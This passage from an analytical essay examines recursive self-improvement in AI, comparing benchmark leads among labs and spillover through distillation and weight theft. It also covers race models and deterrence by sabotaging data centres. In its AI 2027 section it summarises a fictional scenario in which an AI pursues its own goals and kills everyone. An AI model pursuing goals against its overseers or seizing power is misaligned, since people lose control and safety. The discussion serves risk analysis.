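Whether to measure ability or its logarithm matters less for Ord's theorem than for claims about exponential growth. If ability grows past every bound, its logarithm does too, on the same date. But some measures can go to infinity when nothing else does. An AI that fails one task in ten attempts ten tasks per failure on average, and one that fails one in a thousand attempts a thousand. As the success rate approaches 100%, this average goes to infinity, although the AI has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

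METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon could complete tasks like those in the test at any length, but it might still be unable to keep learning on the job or to learn from few examples. Unlimited algorithmic efficiency would also leave gaps if AI still couldn't learn skills where nobody can reliably score the answers.

A few measurements also can't show where a curve is heading. Suppose ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after that. If the pattern continues, it reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it never becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which feedback makes acceleration self-sustaining, which they think AI has probably not reached. Passing that point would be some evidence for an explosion, but Ord's theorem also depends on every later turn of the feedback loop.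 Ord suggests that companies report how long their training cycles take, since a falling generation time could be an important warning.

### Less time to learn from weaker systems

If each new model is much more capable than the last, people have fewer chances to find out what goes wrong with systems of intermediate ability. A thousandfold rise takes about ten months whether ability doubles monthly or grows by 2.3% a day, but the monthly loop produces about ten systems along the way and the daily loop about 300. If a dangerous ability appears after a fiftyfold rise, testers working with the monthly systems would see one 32 times as capable as the first, then one 64 times as capable. With the daily systems, they might catch the problem much closer to where it begins.

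But people would have only a day to study each of the 300, and the developer might not release most of them. Small steps provide useful warnings only if somebody has time to act on them. The possible responses Ord lists include limits on how much capability can rise in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. He stresses that AI could cause trouble even if it made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, since each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Solomonoff raised a similar worry in 1985, imagining cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He pointed out that people had often used such technologies badly even with decades to adjust.

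### Costs, failures and other developers

The theorem takes the gains and durations as given and doesn't estimate how likely a turn is to fail, what it costs or whether enough chips will be available for the next one. Ord told Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion. That judgement about AI doesn't follow from the mathematics, which would allow an explosion if the turns shortened quickly enough.

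Ord's equations also combine all the loops into a single sequence of turns, whereas a real company edits scaffolds, trains models and orders new chips at the same time. The equations describe only one system, without rivals. Burtsev's model includes several developers, each of which can use the others' advances after a delay. The time one company takes to improve its AI may therefore depend partly on how quickly it can copy another's advances.

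## Whether one developer is pulling ahead, 2025–2026

Public tests show little sign that self-improvement is helping one developer pull ahead. If it were, that developer's lead should be growing, but in late 2026 three American companies are close enough to keep overtaking one another. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are roughly three to eight months behind them. But the tests mostly cover released models, and even a small lead could grow quickly if the leader's research sped up first.

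### The American leaders

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is third with 60, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order changes often. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra and eight ahead of Google's best model. Gemini 4 Carbon soon passed both, and by mid-November two newer models had passed it.

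On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 in October, three points above Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress and a five-point lead about four. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models hold the top two places, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably no more than five points behind.

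Differences this small are hard to measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but by late October their scores had risen to 169 and 166. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.5, a model from April, runs from 155 to 166, a range equal to about nine months of progress.

The leader also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including recursive self-improvement, but thought it was poor at software engineering.

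The best evidence for a widening gap is METR's estimate that progress in Anthropic's models has sped up more than progress across the industry. If that difference lasted, Anthropic would pull away. A year of releases is too short to tell whether it will, and the leaders have changed places on the public indexes too often for any separation to be visible yet.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

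Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart (reported in Caixin Global, 2026), which seems to conflict with this. But a small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a long delay. On Epoch's scale, where the leading models score about 170, a 2.7% gap would be nearly five points, or four months of progress.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first public closed model to match each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend, with delays at release of 71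 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

| Trailing model or group | Compared with | Scale | Points behind | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Intelligence Index | about 3 | not measured |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Intelligence Index | 5 | not measured |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | American frontier | Epoch Capabilities Index | not given | 7 months |
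| Open-weight models, average for 2026 | Closed frontier | Epoch Capabilities Index | 8 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3 | Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 31 | 3 months |
| Ergo, December 3 | Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 45 | 6 months |

The average for open-weight models comes from Epoch AI, which had earlier put the gap at three months and seven points. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should mean a lag of almost seven months, not four. One reason for the mismatch is that the frontier advances in jumps. A new leading model can add five points to the gap overnight but only one day to the lag.

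The choice of tests matters even more. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out. Models with released weights were 26 points behind. Most of the new score comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers can't train on them, and the new version includes harder scientific work. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. The longer gaps are probably the better guide to how open models would do on unfamiliar research.

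Cybersecurity matters most in judging whether a lead could become dangerous. In that area, the best open-weight model scored 160 on a version of Epoch's index, and the best closed models scored 171. According to Mantell and Stewart, this puts the open-weight model six to seven months behind. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

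### Leads that the public can't see

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model a month earlier and the other four months earlier. The second company would have a hidden lead of three months, and might already have a better model that it hasn't released. At the frontier's recent pace, a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If research moved three times as fast, it would equal more than ten.

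Such delays do occur. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the month before the date Epoch lists for it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners two weeks before its public release. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. This could apply to Moonshot as well as Anthropic, so the gap between their private models might be smaller or larger than the gap between their public ones. Outsiders would learn more if companies reported when each model finished training and when staff began using it for research.

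### What lets rivals catch up

Published methods can reach every developer at once, but companies publish selectively, and even open-weight developers withhold some details. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data. Researchers who change employers take some of this unpublished knowledge with them. In mid-2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, and by April 2026 its Muse Spark model was within three points of the frontier on Epoch's index. Meta also had a great deal of money and computing power, so hiring doesn't fully explain that result.

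Rivals often share suppliers too. Anthropic trains some of its models on chips designed by Google. Better chips from Nvidia help every company that can buy them, which is the kind of shared improvement Hanson had in mind.

Distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, is the most disputed of these routes. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).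 Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

The test results fit the more moderate view somewhat better. If Chinese models got nearly all their ability from distillation, they should be weakest where they can learn least from American models' outputs. Kimi K3's poor cybersecurity results fit this pattern, since American companies restrict what their models will do in that field, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. But in October Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index, so it probably didn't learn all the skills that test measures from models that scored lower.

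Stealing a model's weights can close a gap faster than distillation because the thief gets a complete copy of the model. The thief still needs enough chips to run it, and doesn't automatically acquire the methods or staff needed to build the next one.

### What helps a leader stay ahead

Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But several American companies share that 72%, so it gives the United States a larger advantage over China than it gives any one of them over the others.

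Revenue pays for more chips. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. Investment can make up for low revenue for a while, and by July 2026 investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) expects closed laboratories may gain a further advantage by training models directly on feedback from their users. The developer of a model that people run on their own computers may never see that feedback.

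A leader could also keep its best model for its own research. Rivals couldn't distil it, and customers couldn't use it to build competing products. But the leader would give up revenue and feedback from the model, and might lose customers to rivals. Withholding a model therefore makes most sense when it would help the company's research more than the chips, staff and data that its sales could buy. That becomes more likely as AI gets better at AI research. The public indexes could therefore become less informative when a growing lead would matter most.

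### A worked race

In a hypothetical race, one developer is three months ahead of its only rival. It is the first to reach the level of ability at which AI makes its developer's research ten times faster.

If nothing leaks, the rival needs three more months to reach the threshold. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival then also moves ten times as fast, so it needs three months to make the same progress. It stays three months behind throughout, but the amount of progress separating the two grows tenfold.

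Spillover shrinks the lead. The leader's pace rises from 1 to 10, and if half of that increase of 9 reaches the rival through copying and shared ideas, the rival moves at 1 + 4.5, or 5.5 times the old pace. The rival then reaches the threshold after 17 days. By then, the leader has moved past the threshold by only about 5.5 months of progress at the old pace.

| Share of the leader's extra pace that reaches the rival | Rival's pace | Time until the rival reaches the threshold | Leader's advantage then, in former progress |
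|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 3 months | 30 months |
| A quarter | 3.25 times | 4 weeks | 9 months |
| Half | 5.5 times | 17 days | 5.5 months |
| Three-quarters | 7.75 times | 12 days | 4 months |
| All | 10 times | 9 days | 3 months |

If a quarter of the leader's extra pace spills over to the rival, the leader loses most of its gain, so partial secrecy may protect a lead poorly. Secrecy becomes more valuable when there are repeated thresholds. Suppose a second threshold comes after another 24 months' worth of progress at the original pace, and makes research a hundred times faster than it was originally. Without spillover, the leader crosses the second threshold before the rival reaches the first, and by the time the rival reaches the first, the leader is 84 months ahead, measured at the original pace. If half of the extra pace spills over at each threshold, the leader is only about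 ten months ahead by the same measure when the rival crosses the second.

At the recent pace of progress, the frontier gains 3.5 points on Epoch's index in three months and 35 points in 30 months. A 35-point gap is roughly the difference between Fable 5.2 and the best models of late 2024. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even if the rival stays only a few months behind, because faster progress turns the same delay into a larger gap in capability.

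The same effect is already visible in a milder form. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models become able to do tasks of a given length 4.4 months after closed models do. It also finds that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, the same delay would mean that closed models could do tasks 2.3 times as long. But Mozilla finds that task lengths are doubling faster for open-weight models, so the delay may be shrinking.

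Progress has sped up gradually rather than in the single jump assumed in the race model. Spillovers may also take time, because a rival may need weeks to train on what it has copied. At ten times the old pace, a five-week delay equals almost a year of progress at the old rate.

### From better AI to power over others

A developer that did 30 months' worth of AI research in three months would still have the same factories, power stations and allies in government. New factories can take years to build. The chip maker TSMC started work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Better AI could shorten the planning and run existing machines more efficiently, but concrete would still take time to set and chemical experiments would still take time to run. Cunningham and colleagues add that political and regulatory limits could delay the use of the AI's inventions.

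A software lead would matter sooner in fields that need little new equipment, such as hacking, finance, persuasion and military planning. Skill in these fields might be enough to take control of equipment that others had built. A lead could therefore be decisive without new factories, but only if the leader could use it before its targets improved their defences, cut off its electricity or sent in the police.

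Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country could become dominant without attacking its rivals. If economic growth keeps speeding up, a country that is slightly ahead can end up producing most of the world's output by growing first. A one-year lead gives it 7% more output than a follower on the same path when output doubles every ten years, but twice the follower's output when output doubles every year.

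The main objection is that countries don't grow separately. The leader in AI would still need imports, including chips made in Taiwan and the Dutch machines that make them, and the countries that supply these could demand a share of the gains or refuse to sell. Technology would also spread to rivals, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. And if growth reached physical limits, the follower would catch up unless the leader had used its lead to prevent that.

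### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, who had earlier argued that a gradual takeoff could still have one winner, developed the idea with four co-authors in *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China steals the weights of one of the company's models in early 2027. By September, OpenBrain's AI is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and a Chinese rival is about two months behind.

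At that pace, two months bring about as much progress as eight years did before. The lead looks enormous but easy to lose, so the Americans are tempted to continue even though their AI shows signs of pursuing its own goals. In one ending they continue, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down, combine the country's computing power under one project and keep control.

The early figure has held up reasonably well. METR's figures for Anthropic imply a speed-up from AI of about 70% by October 2026, though in benchmark scores rather than algorithms. But this doesn't test the later jump to fiftyfold, on which the story depends.

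Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected in 2025 that the leading AI in the scenario gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that other people would have strong AI too, and could use it to find security flaws, detect new diseases and expose manipulation. His objection is persuasive if they can use AI almost as good as the leader's. It is weaker in the scenario's final months, when an AI from two months earlier would be eight years out of date and better defences would still take time to install.

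### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states may try to stop a leading project before they know whether its lead is decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state control of the world. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with espionage and covert interference in training runs and, if those failed, attack the power supply or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb them. Because the great powers know that data centres are vulnerable, each has a reason not to race for sole control.

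Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. Missiles and test explosions are easy to see, but satellites can't photograph an improvement in algorithms. In the worked example of a race without spillover, a state would have only weeks to notice that its rival had crossed the threshold, agree on a response and carry it out. It might also strike by mistake, because ordinary commercial training looks much the same from outside as training that crosses the threshold. The doctrine also differs from nuclear deterrence in that states would threaten to attack a rival to prevent it from becoming stronger, rather than to retaliate after an attack, and this could itself start a war.

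Sabotage would work best against a project that needed a few enormous data centres. It would do little against one that had already moved its weights elsewhere, or against the cheap, easily hidden kind of AI that Byrnes imagines. Deterrence therefore makes a secret attempt at dominance riskier but can't rule one out. The leading company's own government could intervene more easily than a foreign one, because it could demand the company's internal results and control its electricity supply.

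### Improvement spread over many systems

All these arguments assume that somebody is in the lead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could make systems larger, discover a new approach, or use AI to improve AI. Superintelligence could also emerge from large collectives of AI agents. Several of these could happen at once. The report describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, so a collective could qualify even if none of its members did.

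As in Drexler's scenario, collective improvement does not require a program that rewrites itself. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that added up, with relatively few breakthroughs. Many separate agents could share the work of making such changes.

Falling costs would also make AI capabilities widely available. If the computing cost of a fixed task fell fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Customers could switch easily between suppliers, so a company that was once the only supplier would lose most of its power over them. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where being slightly behind an opponent may be as bad as being far behind.

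If one company ran a million cooperating AI agents on its own computers and kept their discoveries private, its rivals would face much the same problem as if it had a single self-improving program. If the agents were spread across many companies that bought from and copied one another, the whole industry could accelerate, as Burtsev's model allows, without any company getting far ahead. People might still find that acceleration hard to control, because there would be no single developer they could ask to stop.
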